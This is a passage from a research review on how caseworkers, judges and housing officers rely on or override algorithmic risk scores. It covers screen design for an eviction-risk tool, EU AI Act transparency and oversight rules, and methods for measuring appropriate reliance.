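The workers hadn't ignored the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. For cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow it automatically either, as their response to wrong scores shows:

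| What the screen displayed | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Any "mandatory" label | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |

Later visits supported the workers' decisions. Among investigated cases with scores of 11–15, more than half of those whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

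Workers were much better at making up for scores that were too low than too high. They showed little sign of correcting overestimates outside the highest range. Even within that range, they investigated most cases wrongly labeled "mandatory", although some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover.

The figures also don't prove that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone would investigate the case regardless of whether the score was 12 or 19. Her decision would follow the true risk more closely than the displayed score did, simply because she had her own evidence.

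De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The screen showed a score without reasons or input values. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers not to bother opening the records. The council's screen carries the same risk. An officer who reads "benefit change: none" could spot a mistake if she knows the tenant, or she could take the line as proof that somebody has checked.

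### Did the workers make the tool fairer?

Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. After the county supplied corrected data, the team repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table covers cases where workers had a choice and shows the share of children whose cases were investigated.

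| Who decided | Black children | White children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so workers kept the tool from widening it but did little to narrow it. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity, but this is true only in comparison with the simulation.

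The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it were right for 46.5%. After the county corrected how it identified children and active cases, the tool was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. They add that the comparison measures workers' accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, although workers also have other aims.

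*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises findings by Kawakami and colleagues that call screeners had minimal information about how the tool worked. The screeners thought it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they made a group game of trying to learn more about it. They were apparently able to override bad scores without understanding the tool, though a better explanation might have saved them the guesswork.

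### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to evaluate a child-protection tool. Foster care placement is a poor measure of such a tool because the agency itself helps decide which children are placed. They ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

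Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. Those teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to things it didn't capture, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think that workers had more time for the new allegation because the score saved them some searching through the family's history. An agency that judged this tool by how often staff acted on high scores would have concluded that it had no effect.

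The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 4% of the sample was Black. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income fell by half, but the drop was not statistically significant. The finding that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone is an estimate, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

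The main difficulty in applying this trial to the council is that the social workers decided together, while a housing officer working alone with a score has no colleague to ask what has changed since the last record. The trial also compared having a score with not having one, so it can't show whether a list of factors would have helped more or got in the way.

### Is over-reliance or disuse the bigger danger?

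Some scores lose their influence over time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's (2018) study of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required courts to use risk assessments before trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. This is better evidence of selective adherence to algorithms than the Dutch experiment, because the decisions were real. However, the study used court records without random assignment, and judges may have known things about the defendants that the records don't contain.

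Interviews with frontline staff also suggest that disuse is more common than deference. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that most often staff combined a tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool came next, and deferring to it was rare. What they did seemed to depend on five things:

- how well they understood the tool
- how they viewed human judgement
- whether they saw value in the tool
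- whether they had a chance to modify it
- whether its results matched their expectations

Interviews probably underestimate how much staff defer to algorithmic scores, since few professionals would say that they follow a computer's recommendations, and some may not notice that they do. Decision logs are more reliable evidence of deference. In Allegheny County, the logs showed that workers exercised real independence but also acted on wrong "mandatory" labels more often than not.

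In the Dutch scandal, officials checked the flagged applications and the discrimination continued, so human review is not always enough. Cases like this come to light because something went badly wrong, and field studies come from agencies willing to let researchers in, so neither shows how often staff defer to scores in a typical office.

Staff in some agencies resist bad scores better than people in most online experiments, and the field results suggest this is because they have more information to check the scores against. A call worker has the caller's account, which the model never saw, and can look up the original records. Someone judging a stranger's loan application on a website has little beyond what is on the screen. An officer who reviews a flag using only the records behind it is in a similar position to the website user, even if she is experienced.

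Staff may also defer more to scores over time. The Allegheny workers had learned to assess families without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after a tool is in place will do as well. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials get used to tools that are usually right, as it did in aviation and healthcare.

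## What should the screen show?

A housing officer, like the call workers in Allegheny County, needs information to check a prediction against, so the council's screen should point her to facts she knows or can find out. The display below is for the household with the 60% estimate.

The last column gives the basis for each part. "Direct" means researchers have tested similar information on people deciding whether to follow a model. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a different kind of task or display. "Judgement" means the choice is based on reasoning alone.

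| Part of the screen | What the officer reads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and error rate | Estimated chance of eviction: 60%. In tests, 100 tenancies had estimates of 55–65%. Of these, 58 ended in eviction and 42 did not. | Direct, but mixed |
| Main factor | Arrears history raised the estimate most. On record: three months' rent owed on 1 March. | Indirect |
| Other factors, in no certain order | Benefit change, household size and recent bereavement raised the estimate. Repair complaints lowered it. | Judgement |
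| Support count | Past tenancies with a recent bereavement: 120 of 4,000. Of the 120, 48 ended in eviction. | Indirect |
| What the tool has not seen | Payments since 1 March, savings, help from relatives. | Direct, but mixed |
| Rank intervals, on a separate page for managers | Across all tenancies: arrears history 1st, benefit change 2nd or 3rd, household size 2nd to 4th, repair complaints 3rd to 5th, recent bereavement 4th or 5th. | Judgement |

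The screen should show the error rate for similar cases. The tool gives the right answer for 80 of 100 tenancies overall, but a "yes" this close to the cut-off was wrong for 42 of 100. An officer who saw only the overall figure would expect about half as many mistakes. The analyst should calculate the rate from tenancies kept out of the training data. In the experiments on confidence scores, this kind of figure changed how often people followed a model but did not reliably improve their decisions. Officers still need the figure, but showing it is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

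The screen shows the main factor with its recorded value and date, but leaves out the "+16". An officer can check "three months' rent owed on 1 March" against the rent account in a couple of minutes. She can't check the 16 points against anything, and she might mistake them for the effect of paying off the debt. The maze experiments suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy, though nobody has tested this line on the screen.

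The analyst can divide the list of factors into groups only where every feature above the line reliably outranks every feature below it. In the global ranking, this is true only just below arrears history. Benefit change reliably outranks repair complaints, but household size lies between them and the data don't separate it from either. The same rule applies to the household's own SHAP values, where it also separates only arrears history in this example. The remaining factors should be listed alphabetically within each direction, because readers would mistake any other order for a ranking.

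Grouping hides some of what the analyst knows, such as that benefit change ranks above repair complaints. The rank intervals keep that information, which a manager can use to decide, for instance, which records to improve first. They don't belong on the officer's page, which is about one household.

The screen should show which cases the support count covers, because a SHAP value has no single count of its own. The evidence for showing the count is indirect, since it comes from officials who were judging research.

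Warnings about what a model may miss helped people price unusual apartments but made no significant difference when a model ignored marital status. The council's warning should therefore name missing information that an officer can find out and that could change her decision. A general warning that "the tool may be incomplete" would apply to every household, and officers would soon stop reading it.

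### Words, bars or dots?

An eviction either happens or it doesn't, so "58 of 100" is enough to show the chance. A forecast of how much a tenant will owe in June is harder to show, because the debt could take many values.

A quantile dotplot shows such a forecast as a pile of dots, each with an equal share of the probability. The version in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) has 20 dots, so each represents a 5% chance. If five dots lie above £2,000, the tenant has a 25% chance of owing more than that. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) points out that the number of dots conveys probability, while the width of an interval bar only marks where 95% of outcomes fall.

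Researchers first tried these dots on bus arrival times. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review of research on measuring and communicating uncertainty, reports that people estimated probabilities more accurately from the dots than from density plots, smooth curves that are highest where outcomes are most likely. The gain was small, between 1 and 3 percentage points of precision.

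Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether the dots also improved decisions. Participants chose when to leave for a bus and earned more for better choices. Some saw only a single predicted arrival time, and others saw dots, curves, intervals or a sentence about the probability. With dotplots, the standard deviation of a person's results was 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for the single time. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by each minute, did nearly as well. Both did better than sentences, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

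*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) analyses the same experiment and notes that a perfectly rational participant who knew how the researchers had generated the arrival times could have worked out the best choice from the average time alone. The dots helped because real people find them easier to use.

These results are a good reason to use dots for a forecast of arrears or repair costs, but they don't apply to the eviction estimate. If the council drew 20 dots to show the plausible eviction rates among similar tenancies, from 48% to 67%, an officer could easily mistake each dot for a tenant. If the council wants a picture, 100 small houses with 58 shaded would match the sentence on the screen. It would show the chance of eviction but not how certain the 58% is.

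The case against error bars is stronger. *MetaExplorer* (2023), which describes a tool for combining the results of several studies, cites widespread misinterpretation of intervals and several evaluations in which dotplots worked better. An animation that shows possible outcomes one at a time reduces errors when untrained people judge the size of an effect, but an officer can't print it or put it in a case file.

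*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that the best display for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision. *Visual Reasoning Strategies* hypothesized that a line marking the average would lead people to discount the uncertainty around it. A large "60%" at the top of the council's screen might do the same, so the number of mistakes should appear next to it in the same size of type.

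Verbal labels such as "likely" or "strong evidence" take up little space, but one officer may read "likely" as 55% and another as 90%. They can also hide the difference between 3 evictions in 4 tenancies and 300 in 400. A label is useful if the council defines it and shows it with the figures, for example "borderline: estimate between 40% and 60%".

### When should the council withhold a ranking?

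The screen should name a main factor only if the analyst's tests rank it first. This could leave many households without a main factor, as it would have in Goldwasser and Hooker's German credit data. For those households, the council should print the factors in one group under the words "The tool cannot tell which of these mattered most". "No factor stands out" would be a different claim, because one factor might matter far more than the others even if the analyst cannot tell which.

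The council should also drop the ranking if equally accurate models of other types put different factors first, or if the record behind the main factor is missing. If almost no past tenancy resembles the household, the estimate is doubtful too, and hiding only the factors would leave the "60%" on the screen without the signs of that doubt. The screen should instead read "No estimate: too few similar tenancies", and the household should go to an officer for a full review, because staff might otherwise treat a missing estimate as a low one.

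### How many cases are enough?

The right minimum count depends on what the officer has to decide. Suppose she wants to know whether more than half of similar tenancies end in eviction. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the observed share among n tenancies would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. For the whole 95% Wilson interval to lie above 50%, the observed share p has to exceed 0.5 by more than 1.96 of these standard errors, which means that

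n > (0.98 / (p − 0.5))²

| Share that ended in eviction | Tenancies needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 60% | 97 |
| 55% | 385 |

A single minimum would therefore be too strict for clear cases or too lax for close ones. Of the 35 past tenancies with a recent bereavement and over two months' arrears, 60% ended in eviction. At that rate, the council would need nearly three times as many tenancies to be confident that the true rate was above half.

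Two rules would handle most cases. The screen would show no rate for fewer than 10 tenancies, the threshold that Barreñada and colleagues suggest for effective sample size. For 10 or more, it would show the count, and if the interval included 50%, it would add "not enough cases to tell whether most such tenants are evicted". Both rules are judgement calls, and the council should check how often they would apply before adopting them, because officers would learn little from a warning that appeared for nine households in ten.

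### Small counts and privacy

Small counts most need a warning, but they could also identify people. Public bodies often hide counts below 5 or 10 in published tables, because a reader who knows one person in a small group may learn something private about them. If the screen showed that all four bereaved tenants on an estate had been evicted, anyone who knew one of them would learn of that tenant's eviction.

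Hiding one number may not be enough. If one page gives 120 bereaved tenants and another gives 117 bereaved tenants with children, a reader can subtract to find the 3 without children. Rounding can distort the statistics more than hiding does. To the nearest five, "3 of 4" becomes "5 of 5", which changes an uncertain 75% to 100%.

An officer rarely needs the exact number, so the screen can protect the people in a small group and still give her the warning she needs. It could say "Fewer than 10 past tenancies, too few to compare." This wording hides some informative results. If nine of nine similar tenants had lost their homes, the Wilson interval would run from 70% to 100%, which is clear evidence of high risk. But showing that result would also reveal the most about the group's members, because they all had the same outcome.

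The council could show smaller counts on an officer's screen than in a tenant's letter or a public report, because an officer who is already allowed to open all the tenancy files learns little private information from a count of four. It should still explain each missing count, since a blank might look like zero. Blanks will be most common for small groups of tenants, whose estimates are the least reliable. Rotterdam's 52 people under 27 would have passed a threshold of 10, but many combinations of age and circumstances among them would not.

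### Asking for the officer's judgement first

The council could also change when the advice appears. An officer would read the case file, record "yes" or "no" with a short reason, and only then see the tool's estimate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested procedures that make people think before they accept advice, known as cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe four of them:

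- People see the advice only if they ask for it.
- They make a decision first and can then change it.
- They wait 30 seconds for the advice.
- They see the explanation but never the advice itself.

According to Le and colleagues, such procedures reduce over-reliance compared with showing advice straight away. They add that the AI was always right in one of the studies, so that study couldn't measure how often people follow wrong advice.

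Le and colleagues' review links the procedures to longer decision times and lower trust. People who see the advice first are faster and more confident, and they find the AI more practical. Another experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw the advice first and people who decided first, although those who decided first were 65% more likely to revise their answers. In studies of radiologists reading X-rays, those who made their own judgement first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

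An officer with forty cases and one afternoon would need three hours and 20 minutes to spend five minutes judging each case independently. If only ten cases were borderline, asking for her judgement first on those alone would take 50 minutes. The tool is most often wrong on borderline cases, and her own information is most likely to help with them. Where the tool is much more accurate than she is, the radiologists' results suggest that asking her first could make decisions worse.

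If the council uses the tool to choose 100 households from 4,000, officers can't follow this procedure for all 4,000. They can judge first only the households whose files they open.

### Evidence for and against each option

Instead of recommending an answer, the screen could give the evidence for and against each possible one and leave the officer to decide. Le and colleagues tested this idea with a measure called weight of evidence. For a possible answer h and a fact x about the case, it is

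log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

A positive result supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. In the council's records, 48 of the 1,200 tenancies that ended in eviction involved a recent bereavement (4%), compared with 72 of the other 2,800 (2.6%). Bereavement is about 1.56 times as common among evictions, so its weight of evidence for eviction is log 1.56, or 0.44. The odds of eviction before considering bereavement are 1,200 to 2,800, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.56 gives odds of 0.67, which is a 40% chance and matches the 48 evictions among the 120 bereaved tenants.

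Le and colleagues' method combines several facts by adding their weights, which is correct only if the facts are independent once the outcome is known. If a benefit change often causes arrears, the council would count much the same evidence twice.

In the experiment, 302 online participants judged whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against each price category, with no recommendation. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

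| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Gap between accepting right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8 points |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 22 points |

Showing people evidence on every option made them much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and it took no longer (about 18 minutes in each group). The second group did badly because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported, and many ignored it. So if the council delays the tool's advice, it should also delay the list of factors.

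Whether the evidence display would help the council depends on how often its tool is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, the display reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and with right ones by 6.6. If officers behaved the same way with a yes/no tool, the display would improve their decisions only if the tool was right less than about 76% of the time. With a tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases, they would make about 70 correct decisions using the display and 71 using a recommendation, compared with 80 if they accepted every answer.

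Among borderline households, where a "yes" is right only 58% of the time, the same calculation gives 63 correct decisions with the evidence display and 59 with a recommendation. This is why the council's screen shows no "yes" or "no" for the household at 60% and sorts the factors by whether they raised or lowered the estimate. For an estimate of 95%, a plain answer is probably better.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the participants were members of the public judging house prices with three options to compare. Some noticed that the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, so they realised the model was unsure. With only two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the council's display would reveal less.

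Evidence can still mislead people. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured "medium" although the right answer was "high", and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium".

### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some tools for public benefits and services. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that ranks social housing applications by urgency is high-risk. Some tools that only identify people who need preventive care are not, as long as nobody uses the results to prioritise or restrict access to a service. If the council were in the EU, its tool would probably be high-risk if it determined who received limited help with rent, but might not be if it only prompted officers to offer advice. The Commission published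 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The current text, on the European Commission's page *Article 13*, also requires performance for specific groups and information about the training data, but only "when appropriate". The article doesn't mention error ranges for explanations, rank intervals or support counts.

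The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. An agency might try to meet this last requirement with a warning on the screen, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it.

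These rules don't apply yet. An amendment passed this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also mentions a deadline of 2 August 2030, which the original Act set for systems that public authorities already use. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help providers show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

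The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a separate right for people affected by a decision. If a high-risk system contributed to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, they can ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of factors explains only the tool's estimate. If an officer refused help because she believed a relative would pay the arrears, the council could explain the decision properly only if she had recorded that reason.

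## How can an agency test whether trust matches reliability?

Nobody has tested the council's proposed screen on housing officers, so the council would have to run its own test. Asking staff what they think of the screen would be easy, but their opinions wouldn't show whether they accept the tool's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

### What questionnaires miss

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust questionnaires, describes one with three questions that predicted whether people intended to rely on a system.

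A trust questionnaire alone can miss differences in how people use a model's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help, and showed half of them which words had influenced the model. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without on a seven-point scale. But people whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's right answer 39% of the time with the highlighting, compared with 30% without it.

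People who trust an AI more may also check it less. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that participants who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often (correlation 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (correlation −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

The wording of the question may have little effect on the answers. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in each skin-lesion prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people answered all three questions in nearly the same way. The council should ask only how likely the tool's answer is to be right, because it can check those replies against what happened.

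### A test on past cases

The council could test its officers on 20 past tenancies each.

1. **Prepare the files.** The analyst picks tenancies that the tool was not trained on and removes everything dated after the prediction, since a later court letter would give the answer away. No officer gets a case she handled.
2. **Record a first judgement.** The officer reads the file and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the tenant will be evicted.
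3. **Show the tool's estimate.** The officer sees one of three displays: the estimate alone, the estimate with the five SHAP bars, or the new screen. An estimate of 50% or more counts as a "yes".
4. **Record the final judgement.** She says how likely the tool is to be right and gives her final answer. She learns the outcomes only after the last case.

This two-step procedure is standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. But judging a case before seeing the estimate can itself reduce over-reliance, so the test may understate over-reliance if officers normally see the estimate immediately. The council could add a test group that sees the estimate immediately.

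In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care doctors up to six difficult cases each and had them judge each case only once. The doctors had AI advice on all but one case, chosen at random. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have given 32%. Doctors without advice chose a best-rated treatment 47% of the time, which was not a significant difference. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and often better than it. A test with only "yes" and "no" can't detect these adjustments, so the council would need a similar expert panel to test how officers choose between debt advice and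 help with a benefit claim.

The council should randomly assign each officer one display to use throughout. If the display changed from case to case, an officer who had just read "too few to compare" might also be more careful with the next household, even if that screen showed no count. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. They show that randomising by case gives biased results when users become more deferential, tired of alerts or better calibrated over time.

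Twenty randomly chosen tenancies would include only about four that the model got wrong, and perhaps none with few similar past cases. The council could instead choose five tenancies of each kind: right answers with many similar past cases, right answers with few, wrong answers with many, and wrong answers with few. Schemmer and colleagues similarly showed each person 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, although their model was right 86% of the time.

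If the test includes extra mistakes, officers may notice that the tool is wrong unusually often and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The analyst should also pick the cases within each group at random. Otherwise, the selection could make the tool's most confident answers look worthless, as in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. To estimate results for normal work, the analyst has to weight the cases to restore the usual mix of right and wrong answers. If the tool is normally right in 16 of 20 cases but in only 10 of the 20 test cases, each right answer counts 1.6 times and each wrong one 0.4 times. The analyst should adjust for the extra low-support cases in the same way.

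### Advice adopted and advice resisted

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, both limited to cases where the person's first answer differs from the tool's:

- **Right advice adopted** is the share of cases in which the officer switches to the tool's answer, out of all those where she was wrong at first and the tool was right.
- **Wrong advice resisted** is the share in which she keeps her answer, out of all those where she was right at first and the tool was wrong.

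Suppose officers start with a wrong answer in 120 cases where the tool is right, and switch to the tool's answer in 48. They have adopted 40% of the right advice. If they start with a right answer in 180 cases where the tool is wrong, and keep it in 126, they have resisted 70% of the wrong advice. The council needs both figures because an officer who always follows the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never changes her mind would score the reverse.

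A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

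Schemmer and colleagues' result is also less clear than they suggest. They argue that the highlighted words did more than make people follow the model, because resistance to wrong advice did not fall significantly. It fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the margin of error was about 8 points either side, so the true fall could be as large as the 9-point rise in adopted advice.

Both measures leave out cases where the officer and the tool agree from the start. If both answers are "no" and the family is then evicted, neither measure counts the mistake. The council should report these shared errors separately.

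### Does the stated chance match the hit rate?

To check calibration, the analyst groups the officers' answers by how likely they thought the tool was to be right, then counts how often it was. After restoring the usual mix of cases, the council might get this result:

| Officers' stated chance | Share of judgements | Average stated chance | Tool was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
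| 60–79% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% or more | 50% | 90% | 84% |

On average, the officers give the tool a 76% chance of being right, and it is right 80% of the time. But from the lowest group to the highest, their average estimate rises by 40 points, while the tool's hit rate rises by only 14. The officers have some sense of when the tool fails, but much less than their estimates imply.

An officer also has to judge her own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tests how well people do this by asking them how many answers they got right and subtracting the true number from their estimate. An officer who estimates 16 out of 20 but got 11 has overestimated herself by five, and may be rejecting advice that is better than her own judgement.

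### Comparing officers with an ideal user

No officer can resist every piece of wrong advice, because some evictions are unpredictable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal user who has the same information and knows how often the person and the model are each right in each kind of case.

Suppose the officers and the tool disagree about 100 households. Among the 60 with many similar past tenancies, the tool is right in 45 cases. Among the 40 with few, it is right in 12. The officers accept the tool's answer for 50 of the 60 and 20 of the 40, but within each group they are no better than chance at choosing when to accept it.

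| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers, always keeping their own answer | 43 |
| Officers, always taking the tool's answer | 57 |
| Officers as they behaved, taking it 70 times | 60 |
| An ideal user who must also take it 70 times | 69 |
| An ideal user free to choose | 73 |

The officers do better than they would by always taking the tool's answer or always keeping their own, but they make 13 fewer right decisions than the ideal user. They lose four of the 13 by taking the tool's answer too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and nine by taking it in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. Telling officers to trust the tool less could recover at most four. A support count might recover more if it helped them recognise the 40 households for which the tool is weak.

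When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school test data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found the same pattern. People followed the AI more than the ideal user would have, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

The ideal score of 73 is an estimate. It may be too low, because sorting households only by their number of similar tenancies ignores other clues in the files that an ideal user could use. Treating every file as unique would make the score too high, because the ideal user would then appear to know every outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both a lower and an upper limit.

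### How many officers does the test need?

Suppose officers accept about half of the tool's wrong answers, and the council wants to know this over-reliance rate to within 10 percentage points. The number of independent decisions needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

These must all be decisions on wrong advice. The share of wrong advice resisted also counts only decisions where the officer was right before seeing the advice. If officers are right beforehand 60% of the time, the council needs 160 decisions on wrong advice to get 96 that count.

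Ten decisions by one officer give the council less information than one decision each by ten officers, because a trusting officer tends to accept advice every time. The correction is the same as for tenancies on one estate. If each officer makes m decisions and those decisions have a correlation of r, the council needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many decisions as it would with one per officer.

| Wrong-advice cases per officer | Officers needed if r = 0.1 | Officers needed if r = 0.4 |
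|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 | 27 | 50 |
| 10 | 19 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 | 42 |

If the correlation is 0.4, the council needs at least 39 officers, no matter how many cases each one judges. It should also give different officers different cases, or the result will apply only to the ten wrong answers that everybody saw.

Comparing displays takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, the council would need about 385 independent decisions on each display. If each officer judges ten wrong-advice cases, and decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 73 officers per display. Detecting a fall to 30% would take about 18 per display. Most councils would have to run the test with other councils or accept that they can detect only large effects.

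Published experiments face the same problem. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) calculated that detecting a small effect required 85 people per display. One of its two studies had to exclude 38% of participants. At that rate, an agency would need to recruit about 137 people per display to keep 85.

### What a pilot with ten users can show

If ten officers each see one wrong answer and five accept it, the 95% Wilson interval for the over-reliance rate is 24–76%. Even if none accept it, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

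Comparing two screens this way gives even weaker evidence. Suppose a new screen cuts over-reliance from 50% to 30%, and five officers try each screen on one wrong answer. There is a 36% chance that the new screen will look the same as the old one or worse.

A pilot is still useful for finding confusing wording, timing the task and planning the size of the main test. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a pilot with 57 people to simulate experiments of different sizes, and found that 300 participants would give a more than 80% chance of detecting the expected effects.

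### What to monitor after launch

Once officers are using the tool, the council should log their first judgement, the estimate, the display version, the final decision and the reason for any override. The override rate alone isn't enough, because it measures reliance rather than the quality of decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often confuse the two.

Outcomes are harder to interpret than in the test, because the council's help changes them. If officers help 100 households after a "yes" and 30 are evicted anyway, the tool may have been right anywhere from 30 to 100 times, depending on how many evictions the help prevented. Outcomes for households that officers chose not to help don't resolve this uncertainty either, because officers had reasons to think those households were safer.

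If the council can't help everyone, it could choose at random among households with similar needs and compare those it helped with those it didn't. It could also record the tool's estimates for some months before launch without showing them to officers. Officers would still help some tenants, but the tool would not influence whom they chose.

The model can also become less accurate, for example after a change in the benefit rules. Suppose 58 of 100 tenancies with estimates of 55–65% ended in eviction before launch, and 45 of 100 such tenancies did a year later. Even a drop this large is only 1.9 standard errors and could still be chance. The council can spot some problems sooner by watching the inputs for changes such as a sudden rise in missing arrears records. Whenever it retrains the model, it has to recalculate the error rates and counts on the screen.

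Officers' behaviour may change even if the model doesn't. Wang and Baiocchi suggest separating the effect of first seeing a tool from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose officers who have never used the council's tool are right 66% of the time, first-time users 72% and regular users 69%. The tool raises accuracy by 6 points at first, but accuracy then falls by 3 points as officers get used to it. If regular users are right only 62% of the time when the tool is unavailable, they may have lost some skill.

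Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some officers start and stop using the tool at different, randomly chosen times, some use it throughout, and others never use it. They tested the design in simulations. It assumes that nobody updates the model during the trial. A simpler check would be to give each officer a few past cases with known outcomes every few months.

### Can simulated users replace staff?

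An agency with few officers might test a language model in their place. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried this with 14 models that process text and images. The researchers adapted five earlier studies of explanations and checked whether the models ranked the displays in the same order as people had.

In the study on reliance, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. They were most accurate when they saw the AI's prediction with similar past cases, less accurate with no AI help and least accurate when they saw the prediction with feature contributions. The models' average rank correlation with this order was 0.67 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.80). Four models reproduced the order exactly, and nine swapped two neighbouring displays. With only three displays, a random order would have a positive correlation half the time.

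The study also measured overall accuracy, so it can't show whether the models accept wrong advice as often as people do. In a second reliance task, using written biographies, the models did so well on their own that advice could improve their accuracy only a little. The same problem would arise if a model read a tenant's file better than a tired officer does.

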